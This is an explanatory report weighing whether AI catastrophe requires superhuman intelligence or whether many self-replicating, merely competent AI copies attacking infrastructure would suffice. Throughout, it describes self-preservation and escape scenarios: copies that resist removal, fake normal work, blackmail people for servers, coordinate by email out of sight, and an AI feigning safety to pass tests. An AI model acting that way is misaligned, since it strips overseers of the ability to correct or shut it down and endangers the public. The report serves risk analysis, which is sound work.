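# Whether AI catastrophe requires superhuman intelligence, or whether self-replication and hacking of infrastructure would suffice

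## What counts as catastrophe, as smarter than humans and as autonomous replication

Most warnings about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) concern superintelligence, meaning a system that outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work. But some researchers worry about a program no smarter than a competent human hacker that copies itself a million times and works continuously on all those computers at once. Whether these copies could do what people usually fear only from a superintelligence depends on facts about hacking, power stations and how societies recover from shocks. It also depends on how people define "catastrophe", "smarter than humans" and "replication". Each term has several meanings, and people who seem to disagree about AI are sometimes just using them differently.

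### From a costly disaster to extinction

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), which covers the largest AI models, counts harm as catastrophic if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, provided the model did one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An AI system that broke into company networks and destroyed $1.2 billion of property before engineers shut it down would meet this definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at about $1.4 billion and would class the same event as only a "deviation". *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger) reserves the word "catastrophe" for human extinction or the end of civilisation, and the event would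 fall far short of that.

American federal law defines these terms more carefully than most of the debate does. Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Domestic Security*, separately defines a "catastrophic incident" (extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in an area), a "global catastrophic risk" (events that set back civilisation worldwide) and an "existential risk" (extinction only). *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines existential risk more broadly, to include any catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, such as a permanent dystopia.

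This report distinguishes three outcomes. In a costly disaster, people lose a lot of money and some may die, but services are restored and society carries on. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death, or the lasting loss of services a society depends on, whether or not humanity recovers. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Under these definitions, the $1.2 billion break-in is a costly disaster, regardless of what California calls it. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, already expect AI misbehaviour, including incidents that cause physical damage or disruption, to become a routine part of business and national risk.

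Most of the concrete scenarios researchers have described are worse than routine harm but fall short of extinction. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the cost of the outcome. Four of those ended in extinction. The other eight, including two disruptions of critical infrastructure and two engineered pandemics, ended in great damage that people could eventually contain. In one of them, by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, severely slowing operations at hospitals and ports. The AI resists removal when people take the systems offline, but they slowly recover.

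The ratio of eight to four reflects what authors chose to write about rather than how likely the outcomes are. Extinction may also be over-represented among the "concrete" cases because, as Stix and colleagues admit, its cost is unusually easy to estimate. They rank scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but they had to use the same cost estimate for both, so their graph cannot show a scenario that is terrible but brief. The distinction is still useful, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses it in its review of definitions.

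It is easy to confuse extinction with other catastrophic outcomes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the default course of AI development has an unacceptably high likelihood of ending in human extinction, while a RAND scientist argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction "wouldn't be that easy". These positions conflict, but neither settles whether a million copies of an AI with average hacking skills could black out a country for months. A person could consistently doubt extinction and still expect such a blackout, or fear extinction and consider the blackout minor by comparison.

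"Loss of control" has the same problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. But *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that the term technically covers both a chatbot that slips past a guardrail and a superintelligence that resists shutdown while gathering resources across the globe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humans can lose control of their affairs without any AI gaining it. Enough disruption would be sufficient, so the copies in the million-hacker story don't have to govern anything or want to.

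### Smarter at what?

Human-level AI is about as good as a skilled professional at most work done on a computer. Superhuman AI is better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. AI systems don't progress evenly from one to the other. Bengio and colleagues call AI abilities "jagged" because in February 2026 the leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, yet struggled to count the objects in a picture, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors during long tasks. AI's strongest abilities have improved since, and as of late 2026 the best models outperform experts in mathematics and parts of computer security, but they are still unreliable at some things that most people find easy.

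An AI can be better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, so "is it smarter than us?" doesn't have a yes-or-no answer. Being very good at finding software flaws would help an agent replicate, but if it were also bad at recovering from its own mistakes, it would be less likely to last a month with nobody to restart it.

Before today's models existed, Turchin and Denkenberger argued that an AI system could be narrowly superhuman, better than people only at searching for vulnerabilities or writing deceptive emails. Such a system could not improve itself, but it could still affect a very large amount of hardware. The damage would depend on how many machines it reached and what those machines could do; a virus in nuclear weapons controls would not have to reach many to do great harm. In their extinction scenario, however, the virus takes over billions of sophisticated, largely autonomous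 robots. Those robots don't exist, so the argument gives much more reason to worry about catastrophe than about extinction today.

Some definitions settle the matter before anyone has looked at evidence. Stix and colleagues found that certain authors tie loss of control to AI more intelligent than people, or to superintelligence outright, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks only for a "sufficiently capable machine". Hendrycks and colleagues describe their "rogue AIs" category as the problem of controlling agents far more intelligent than humans. If losing control means that, then of course only superhuman AI can bring it about, and nobody has learned anything. (The same overview lists the deliberate release of uncontrolled agents under a different heading, malicious use.)

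The word "superhuman" is more useful if it describes only what a single copy of an AI can do, with numbers and speed treated as separate advantages. A million copies of an AI, each as good as a competent human hacker and never sleeping, would outwork any security agency on Earth. If that made the group superhuman, ordinary competence could never cause a catastrophe by definition, because any group large enough to cause one would no longer count as ordinary.

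### What it takes to run a copy

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the file, so nobody has to steal it. Companies generally keep the weights of their most capable models on guarded servers and give customers access over the internet.

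An agent is a model combined with a second program that connects it to tools, so that it can act in the world. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how the two work together in a loop. The connecting program gives the model a goal, and the model writes its next action. The program carries out that action on a computer and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing again. A rogue agent is one that keeps running outside the control of anyone entitled to stop it. A working copy of a rogue agent needs the model's weights, the connecting program and a machine that can run them.

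That last requirement separates AI from older self-spreading software. A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human action, is usually small and can run on nearly anything it infects, but a large model can't. One of Kinniment and colleagues' test tasks was to install an open model with six billion weights on a rented server. At two bytes per weight, such a model needs 12 gigabytes of memory just to load, and the leading models are many times bigger and need specialised chips to run at a useful speed. A rogue agent could therefore probably run on far fewer machines than it could attack. It might break into ten thousand office computers and find none that could hold another copy of it.

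Some machines that could never run a copy of the AI would still matter to an attacker. These include operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as power grids, pipelines and water works. RAND researchers group the control systems for water and power with robots and drones as "cyber-physical systems", in which a command moves something in the real world. An attacker who gets into a utility's email has not necessarily got into the controls of its pumps.

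### How self-copying became a danger sign

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) traces the idea to July 2023, when METR, a non-profit then also known as ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed testing for "autonomous replication and adaptation". In the paper setting out the proposal, Kinniment and colleagues count a system as capable of this to the extent that it can do four things by itself: make money, by freelance work or by crime; turn money or other resources into more computing power; install its weights and connecting program on new machines and improve itself; and notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another. Autonomous replication in the narrow sense is only one part of that list, and means that an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. Anthropic,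 the developer of Claude, later used a variant that emphasised hacking and deceiving people more.

The definition does not require that the system escape from its developer. This is reasonable, because someone could leak or steal the weights. The danger would then depend on what the system can do next, perhaps after the thief has retrained it.

Kinniment and colleagues argue that safety testers will find it hard to set an upper limit on the harm a model could do if it can replicate itself. Testers would have to consider years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, which might earn money, buy more computers, retrain themselves and build better successors. In an early version of the million-hacker question, the researchers suggest that at this scale even "low-tech" threats could cause significant harm. Their examples are ransomware (software that locks up a victim's files for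 payment), blackmail, manipulation and paying people to commit crimes, none of which requires superhuman intelligence. But significant harm can fall well short of catastrophe. The paper offers the point as a reason for caution, and does not predict a catastrophe or estimate how much damage a given number of copies could do.

The agents of 2023 were far from capable of autonomous replication. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents using OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and gave them 12 tasks. They expected a truly self-replicating system to manage most or all of these. Between them, the four agents completed four tasks, such as finding a password in a file system and making a phone call. In a phishing test on a consenting student, the best-documented agent researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing login page and got stuck in a loop. Another agent, asked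 to make sure its own program would restart after a crash, issued a command that would have shut the program down if the test had not used a stand-in.

During these tests, human overseers overrode the models' refusals because the aim was to measure capability (what a model can do if it tries) rather than tendency (what it does without being told to). Bengio and colleagues consider both necessary for a severe loss of control, along with a setting that gives the system access and opportunity. The 2023 results concern only capability, and the researchers warned that these results gave no good assurance about the next generation of models. METR has since developed a fuller threat model of how a population of copies might grow.

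### Four claims that have to hold together

Suppose someone believes that replication by merely competent AI would be enough for an existential catastrophe. They are committed to four claims at once:

1. Copies can spread to many computers.
2. People cannot remove them, or not in time.
3. The copies can do large physical or economic harm.
4. The harm is beyond recovery.

In terms of probability, the chance of the whole is a chain:

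P(all four) = P(spread) × P(no removal, given spread) × P(large harm, given both) × P(no recovery, given all three)

With a made-up 50% at every step, the result is about 6%, so a person can find each step as likely as not and still think the whole story improbable. Each step's probability should be estimated given that the earlier steps have happened. Copies that survive for years have more time to do damage than copies that last a weekend, so someone who estimates each claim separately and multiplies will probably get too low a result.

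A costly disaster requires only some spread and some harm, and the copies can all be gone within days. A catastrophe requires harm that is vast or long-lasting. Harm can last because the copies keep coming back or because they broke equipment that takes a long time to replace. Permanent harm requires still more. Stix and colleagues measure persistence by how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to halt the damage already under way. Their measure doesn't cover rebuilding afterwards, which is the subject of the claim about recovery.

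No single kind of evidence covers all four claims. Tests in which a model copies itself across a network are evidence about spread, but not about how fast a grid operator can restore power. Old worms and their cleanup are evidence about removal. Blackouts and past cyberattacks are evidence about harm and recovery, though the attackers were people with their own, often limited, aims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of what safety researchers should work on, describes the present evidence as concerning component capabilities rather than any ability of current systems to cause full loss of control. Tests of tendency address a question that comes before all four claims, which is whether an AI system would try to replicate or attack infrastructure unprompted. It might not need to, since the same document notes that people could deliberately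 release highly autonomous systems.

The claim about recovery has the least evidence, and it's hard to see how that could change. Humanity has recovered from every disaster so far, so there is no failed recovery of the whole species to study.

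## Arguments that only superhuman AI could bring about catastrophe

People who warn about superintelligence say much less about a million AIs that are only as capable as competent human hackers. Some sceptics argue that such AIs would fail, because software would stop running if the power grid failed and defenders will have AI too. They add that even a terrible disaster would leave survivors, who could rebuild.

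### Out-thinking all opposition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let whoever holds it dominate the world completely. He argues that a superintelligent AI might gain such a lead, and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more certain, as the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes clear. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. MIRI's *The Problem* sets out the institute's case, which comes down to this:

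1. AI progress will not stop at human level, and AI that far outperforms people at everything will probably follow quickly.
2. That AI will invent technology so much faster than people that it gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. It will probably have goals that conflict with human survival, because nobody knows how to give it the right ones.
4. So if anyone builds it, the expected outcome is human extinction.

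The claim about technology rests mostly on speed. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times faster than people, so that each week they do almost 200 years of thinking. MIRI admits that their experiments would not speed up nearly as much, but it expects the AI to plan each test carefully and to favour very small machines, which are faster to build and try out. It compares the resulting war to a modern army fighting one from the 11th century. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at over 90% if governments do nothing.

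The careers charity 80,000 Hours retells one of Bostrom's scenarios for such a victory. Researchers build an AI that can improve itself, and it passes every safety test because it has worked out that it must look safe to get released. For a while the economy booms. Then one day everyone on Earth dies, perhaps from a weapon the AI has made in secret. A reader commented below the article that no plan in history has gone that perfectly, and that an AI can't practise conquering the world before it tries. MIRI thinks the AI could prepare many attempts at once, and only one would have to work. But any attempt that failed early would give people a warning.

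Even if MIRI is right about all of this, it wouldn't follow that *only* a superhuman AI could cause a catastrophe. Showing that superhuman AI would be catastrophic doesn't show that weaker AI is safe. Cappelen (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduces the usual case to two premises, neither of which is about weaker AI: AI will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity.

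Yudkowsky and his colleagues come close to believing that weaker AI couldn't cause a catastrophe. MIRI writes that an AI that tries to stop people interfering with it "may only be a nuisance" while it is less intelligent than humans, and its examples of "limited AI mishaps" are a wave of bot-driven misinformation during a health emergency and an internet slowdown. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, in TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that the key issue is what happens after AI becomes smarter than people, rather than "human-competitive" intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using "current, safe AI applications". They all see the danger of extinction in smarter-than-human AI, but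 they don't argue in these texts that a million ordinary hackers couldn't black out a country for months.

Proponents of this view say little about human-level AI partly because they don't expect it to last. MIRI notes that in the board game Go, AI went in about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. If AI improves as quickly at hacking, research and other skills, human-level systems would soon give way to more dangerous ones. Bostrom thinks the jump to superintelligence could even start from a system that is below human level at most things but talented at coding and AI research. In that case, the catastrophe could begin with an AI that isn't superhuman, even if only a superhuman one could finish humanity off.

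Salib and Goldstein (2026) think human-level AI could bring about a catastrophe without a decisive advantage. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they use game theory to argue that under present law, people and human-level AI systems with conflicting goals will probably end up in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by attacking, whatever the other did, although both would be better off if neither attacked. An AI that expects people to switch it off has a reason to strike first, and people who expect it to strike have a reason to switch it off. Evenly matched countries have killed millions of each other's citizens, so the outcome could be terrible even if nobody wins. But human-level intelligence alone would not give an AI the means to fight.

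Other replies assume a less capable AI, but still one with more than ordinary competence. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog essay, considers an AI without advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement or superhuman persuasion, the three abilities that extinction stories most often rely on. It argues that this AI would still be dangerous, because an army doesn't have to be better at everything to win a war. However, the AI also thinks 100 times faster than a person and plans better than anyone, so it is much more capable than a competent hacker. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* raises the possibility that highly destructive ideas are available to "minds only mildly beyond our own", and Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, bases its argument on the sheer number of AIs there could be.

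### Destroying its own hosts

Computers need power, cooling and spare parts, and people supply them. Replying to Lukas Gloor's *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* (2024) on the internet forum LessWrong, a commenter used this dependence to argue that even AI slightly smarter than humans would be fairly safe at first. The argument has four steps:

1. AI cannot run for long without power stations, chip factories and repair crews.
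2. People do most of that work, and robots cannot yet replace them.
3. An AI that killed most people or wrecked the infrastructure would therefore soon stop running.
4. An AI clever enough to plan such an attack would foresee this, so it will not attack until it can do without people.

The commenter added that software would lose a physical fight, so anyone who caught an AI plotting could simply unplug it.

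Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls AI "self-sufficient" once it could keep growing its own population if every human died, which means running the mines, factories and power stations itself. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she considers this plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she says that self-sufficiency "seems like a requirement" for AI to carry out human extinction. She guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it.

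Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not to arrive within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median guess is 50 years. Much of their disagreement is about robots. Lee once visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches, and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later, the company is far bigger, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He thinks humanoid robots have poor hands and are nowhere near as cheap and durable as a human body. Cotra suspects that their AI limits them more than their hardware does, and that better AI would fix this.

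Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. He says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only their machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know is not in the books. Cotra replies that companies will probably train AI to do those workers' jobs, because they can make money by doing so.

AI wouldn't necessarily have to replace everybody. Lee accepts that it could in theory run a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, and that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. Ajeya Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI needs. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, she argues, a takeover might require only a small group of coerced or willing people. Lee doesn't believe the number could fall that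 far, because the work is so spread out. If AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Even if Lee is right about how long AI will need human workers, the protection this gives is temporary, because Cotra also describes a stage long after self-sufficiency when every country relies on a fully automated military and AI could trivially take over the world.

The argument also has a major weakness today, because it assumes that the attacker would foresee its own end and hold back. A computer worm doesn't plan for its survival. Just as a biological virus can kill its hosts so quickly that it dies out, copies of a self-replicating program might shut themselves down by cutting off a region's electricity, and engineers would still have to replace any equipment the copies had broken. People who release such a program may not care whether it or anyone else survives. Nintil's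 essay assumes an AI with the goal of making Earth uninhabitable, and suggests that its creators might be people who want to end suffering by ending life.

Even an AI that wants to survive needs only some of the world's infrastructure. It could black out one country while running on computers in another. In the LessWrong discussion, someone pointed out that solar panels need little attention and that dams and nuclear plants might run by themselves for weeks or months, so an AI could rebuild from a single working site. That is much less time than the decades Lee thinks a lost chip industry might take to restart, so this is a weak reply to the dependence argument when the concern is extinction. But the dependence argument gives very little reason to think that a single country's power grid is safe.

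### Defenders with AI of their own

The adaptation argument is that defenders could keep up with a rogue AI that is only about as good as a human expert. Governments and companies already employ people just as good, and they can run the same kinds of AI openly and on far more computers. They also learn from each attack, and can patch the flaw, disconnect what they can't fix and rebuild what is broken. If they do this fast enough, the harm stops short of catastrophe. An attacker would have to be much cleverer than the defenders to stay ahead of them for long, which suggests that catastrophe would require superhuman AI.

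The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* similarly recommends resilience as the main defence against catastrophic risks, and warns that drastic measures against superintelligence will make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. Nintil's essay also favours resilience, on the grounds that it may be easier to achieve than giving AI the right goals. It argues that the odds of AI defeating humanity depend on the AI's surroundings. A small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle or in 17th-century London couldn't do much. Today an AI could rent computing power almost anonymously and deal with people who never expect to meet it, but societies could change both of these conditions.

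Conflict between AI systems might also help defenders. The reader who objected to 80,000 Hours' scenario argues that if AI systems gather power slowly, rivals with different goals will have time to appear, and each will see the others as its biggest threat. They might fight each other, or one might attack humanity prematurely, to keep people from building more competitors. The reader expects an AI to lose an open war today, since it needs electricity and nearly all military equipment has parts that people work by hand. That may be right, but a war that humanity wins could still be a catastrophe.

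The main weakness of the adaptation argument is that "the defenders" are thousands of separate organisations, many of them slow. One expert told 80,000 Hours that when banks and national energy grids hire professional security testers to break in, the testers frequently succeed. After thieves stole $624 million from the cryptocurrency network Ronin, nobody noticed for six days. MIRI focuses on superintelligence, but it is also pessimistic about how people would handle a much smaller threat. It expects organisational confusion, disputes over jurisdiction, legal challenges and needless collateral harm if there is no agreed way to shut AI systems down. It also expects shutdowns to become more costly as the economy comes to rely on AI, so defenders may hesitate to disconnect systems under attack.

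This argument is much stronger against scenarios where the harm never ends than against sudden harm. If an attack goes on for years, the attackers have to keep finding new weaknesses while the defenders close the old ones. An attack that is over in an afternoon leaves nobody time to adapt, so people can only repair the damage.

### Leaving survivors

Even if the defenders failed, an attacker would have to reach nearly everyone to cause extinction, and people live on every continent, in most climates and often far from any city. A disaster that killed all but a few per cent of people would still leave hundreds of millions alive. They would presumably recover, so on this view human-level AI could do enormous harm but could not cause an existential catastrophe.

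Researchers at RAND examined three ways AI might contribute to extinction: nuclear war, pathogens and malicious interference with the climate. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they judged that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. But they thought it could cause "considerable devastation" if people programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

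Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who wrote the article in Scientific American, lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, as ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports. It would have to want extinction, control tools such as nuclear weapons or chemical plants, persuade people to help while staying hidden, and keep operating after society collapsed. Without all four, he says, its plan would fail. He also says an AI could avoid having to hunt down survivors by releasing a few hundred megatons of gases that heat the Earth until nobody can live anywhere. It would be very hard for an AI that relied on hacking to make that much gas without anyone noticing.

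Most of Vermeer's conditions are unnecessary for a catastrophe short of extinction. A worm could cause one without having a goal or continuing to run after it has done its damage. One participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed that an engineered virus could kill more than 90% of people, but that killing more than 99% probably wouldn't be possible until robots could do human work. Losing 90% would mean more than seven billion deaths, but humanity would survive with roughly 800 million people, about as many as were alive in the mid-18th century.

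The argument also assumes that survivors would recover. Lee's story about the chip workers applies to people as much as to AI. If losing one industry's workers could set the world back by decades, survivors who had lost most of the workers in every industry might need far longer to recover. They might still recover eventually, but nobody has a good way to tell how long a delay would be too long.

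An existential catastrophe could also leave billions of people alive. 80,000 Hours describes a world in which AI systems make more and more decisions by pursuing simple measurements, such as the number of complaints to the police, instead of what people actually want. In one version, people can no longer correct the systems, and they survive but have no say over anything. This scenario doesn't support the claim that human-level AI could cause a catastrophe by hacking, though, because people lose control only once the systems become too capable and too complex for them to correct.

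### Which outcomes the arguments cover

The arguments about dependence, adaptation and survivors support one another as reasons to doubt that an AI could cause extinction. An attacker would have to reach people everywhere, act faster than they could respond, and either keep itself running without them or kill everyone before it stopped running. It's hard to see how a merely competent AI could do this when mines and power stations have not yet been automated.

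These arguments are much weaker for a catastrophe that falls short of extinction. Bostrom's and MIRI's argument covers what superhuman AI would do and leaves open what weaker AI could do. Dependence on humans might restrain an AI that plans for its own survival, but it wouldn't restrain a worm or the people who release one. Mass death is possible even if some people survive. Society could adapt to the threat, but how well that protects essential services depends on how quickly the slowest organisations running them adapt. None of the arguments gives a reason to think a costly disaster would require superhuman AI, and MIRI and the LessWrong commenter both expect that weaker systems could cause some trouble.

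These arguments make a collapse from which humanity never recovers look unlikely, but they rule it out less firmly than they rule out extinction. Such a collapse would take less than killing everyone, and nobody knows how much less.

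## Arguments that speed and numbers would be enough

People who think ordinary competence would be enough for a catastrophe usually argue from scale, which can mean several advantages. An AI could have many copies, fast copies, or copies so alike that they share a goal (or a weakness). These help with different things, and an argument for one often gives little support to the others.

### How many copies there could be

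On Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky accepts that a superintelligent AI would be dangerous but argues that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer, and supposes that it arrives around 2036. Training such a system takes vastly more computing than running it. Whoever trained it would therefore have enough computing power to run an enormous number of copies. His calculation counts single steps of arithmetic, called operations:

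- Training the AI takes 10^30 operations.
- Running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second.
- 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years.

The computing power used to train the AI system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 6% of the world's working-age population.

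The number that could run at the same time depends on how long the training took:

copies at once = training operations ÷ (seconds of training × operations per second for one copy)

If training an AI took a year, the machines used to train it could run about 300 million copies of it at once. Training runs of about 100 days have been common, according to *Counting AGIs*, an essay that compares several such estimates. Machines fast enough to finish the same training in 100 days could run more than a billion copies.

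Both of Karnofsky's inputs are guesses adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in her central estimate, and using her figure would divide the number of copies by ten. His conclusion could still hold despite some error, though. Even if his count were 100 times too high, there would still be 3 million copies, more than the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer.

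Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, has since tried the same exercise on a real AI. Its *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that OpenAI's hardware could do the work of about 7 million people in 2025, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The interval is wide because nobody knows how to convert a model's output into human labour. OpenAI's GPT-5 was producing roughly 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A person thinks at about 240,000 tokens per working day, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to finish a software task that takes a person an hour, which would make it equal to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Dividing the hardware's speed by a guess at the speed of the human brain gives only about 100,000 workers, or about a million with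 Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 operations per second for the brain.

The gap between 80 million and 2.4 million matters because a model that matches an expert only by reasoning at great length uses up hardware that could have run other copies. The first AI to reach expert level at hacking might therefore run in far fewer copies than Karnofsky's calculation suggests. Epoch AI also counted only work that GPT-5 was able to do, and GPT-5 couldn't have replaced 7 million employees.

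The number of AI agents has been rising quickly. By October 2026, Epoch AI expected the computing capacity that companies are building to support more agents than the United States has workers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in June 2026, the top 1% of daily users of its coding agent, Codex, within the company regularly got more than 60 hours of agent work per day by running several agents at once.

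MIRI and Bostrom would reply that AI won't stay at human level long enough for speed and numbers to matter. *Counting AGIs* lists some reasons why it might. Progress could hit a technical plateau, governments could ban further development, a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, or companies could keep their promises to stop. If AI did stay at human level, which nothing guarantees, its effect on the world would depend largely on the number of copies.

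### Whether they would work together

A large population of AIs is dangerous only if enough of them are on the same side. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that people keep building AI systems that, "for some weird reason", coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reason for later essays. He compares these AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, but mainly because he stipulates that these humans are hostile.

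Karnofsky relies on the premise when he answers objections. Some people expect a balance of power, because many companies and governments will have AI and can use it against whoever attacks. Karnofsky replies that this won't help if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate with one another, because then only the total strength of AIs and humans matters. That's true, but if most copies keep doing what their users ask, the defenders have a huge workforce too. If 1% of 300 million copies went rogue, there would be 3 million attackers and 297 million potential defenders. The attackers could still do great damage if attacking is much easier than defending, but they wouldn't have the advantage of numbers.

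Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries about large populations of AI but doubts that they would all pursue the same goal. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He says many pessimists wrongly assume that a model pursues a single, narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from. He thinks some of the resulting strange behaviour will probably be persistent and destructive, and models are becoming more coherent as they take on longer tasks. Copies could therefore conspire, but Karnofsky's premise that they would all join in is a much stronger claim.

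The AIs would also have to communicate, which Karnofsky suggests they could do by opening email accounts. Investigators can read emails, but they might miss a plot if they relied on the same AI to look for it.

### Whether they would keep their computers

Karnofsky agrees that people's ability to switch off computers would make things harder for the AIs, but he describes several ways around it. The copies might exploit flaws in their company's security and fake evidence that they are working normally. They might persuade, pay or blackmail people to rent servers for them. Eventually they might have what he calls an "AI headquarters", which would legally belong to a human and so attract little attention. By the time anyone understood what it was for, it might be strong enough that governments would hesitate to attack it.

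Faking normal work on such a scale would be difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so at least two organisations can usually cut off the power. In 2025, OpenAI also used about half of its computing to serve around a billion customers. If rogue copies took over those machines and stopped answering, people would notice within minutes.

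The figure of 300 million copies also depends on controlling all of the developer's hardware. Copies that had to escape and find new computers would start with almost none. Karnofsky argues separately that if people were cautious and ran very few human-level AIs, the world would contain a great deal of computing power that any escaped AI could fill with copies of itself. He uses the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase for this, "dry tinder everywhere". A single AI might hack enough servers for a few copies, recruit a few people, make money and rent more servers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* lists smaller AI developers, open-weight models, image generators and biology as likely users of the hardware outside the top companies. But this means other people are already paying for those machines and using them.

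### What speed adds

The same hardware can run many slow copies of an AI or fewer fast ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, projects that a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Amodei expects millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Both forecasts concern AI much smarter than people, so neither shows that a merely competent AI could do the same damage, though such an AI could also be fast.

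Many copies of an AI are useful when a job splits into independent parts. A million copies could examine a million different computers for weaknesses at the same time. They are less useful when each step depends on the result of the one before, as it often does when an intruder moves through an unfamiliar network. Fifty copies can't do those steps at the same time, but one copy that thinks 50 times faster can finish them sooner. Even then, as Amodei points out, the AI may have to wait for the physical world or for slower software. For example, it may be unable to continue an attack until an engineer logs in.

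Speed would help an AI mainly by leaving people less time to respond, which weakens the adaptation argument. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading programs reacted to one another and about a trillion dollars of share value vanished in minutes. Those programs were far below human-level intelligence. The market soon recovered, so the episode is better evidence that fast machines can cause sudden harm than that they can cause lasting harm.

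Wars are harder to undo. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a "flash war", in which automated defences mistake an accident for an attack and strike back before anyone can intervene. A leak in 2014 revealed that America's National Security Agency was developing a system called MonsterMind to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, and some suggested it might one day retaliate by itself. If defenders wait for human approval, a fast attacker may get there first, but if they automate their response, their own mistakes will happen faster too. Automatically disconnecting a computer is much safer than automatically attacking another country.

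### What sameness adds

Human conspirators have to find one another, agree on a plan and worry about traitors. Copies of one model have the same weights, so if one would join a plot, the others probably would too in the same circumstances. This is the best reason to think that a million AIs might cooperate better than a million people. But copies rarely face the same circumstances. One is drafting a contract, another is fixing a website, and each has different instructions and information. Copies might also share a selfish goal. If each one tried to keep itself running, they would compete for the same server.

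Copies of a model can fail together without cooperating, because they share the same flaws. If a hospital, a bank and a power company all use the same model, whatever makes it fail in one place might make it fail in all three. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales, in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), points out that AI could make fewer mistakes than people and still cause bigger accidents, if it runs interconnected systems that fail together. In that case the copies wouldn't have to spread or escape, because companies would already have installed them.

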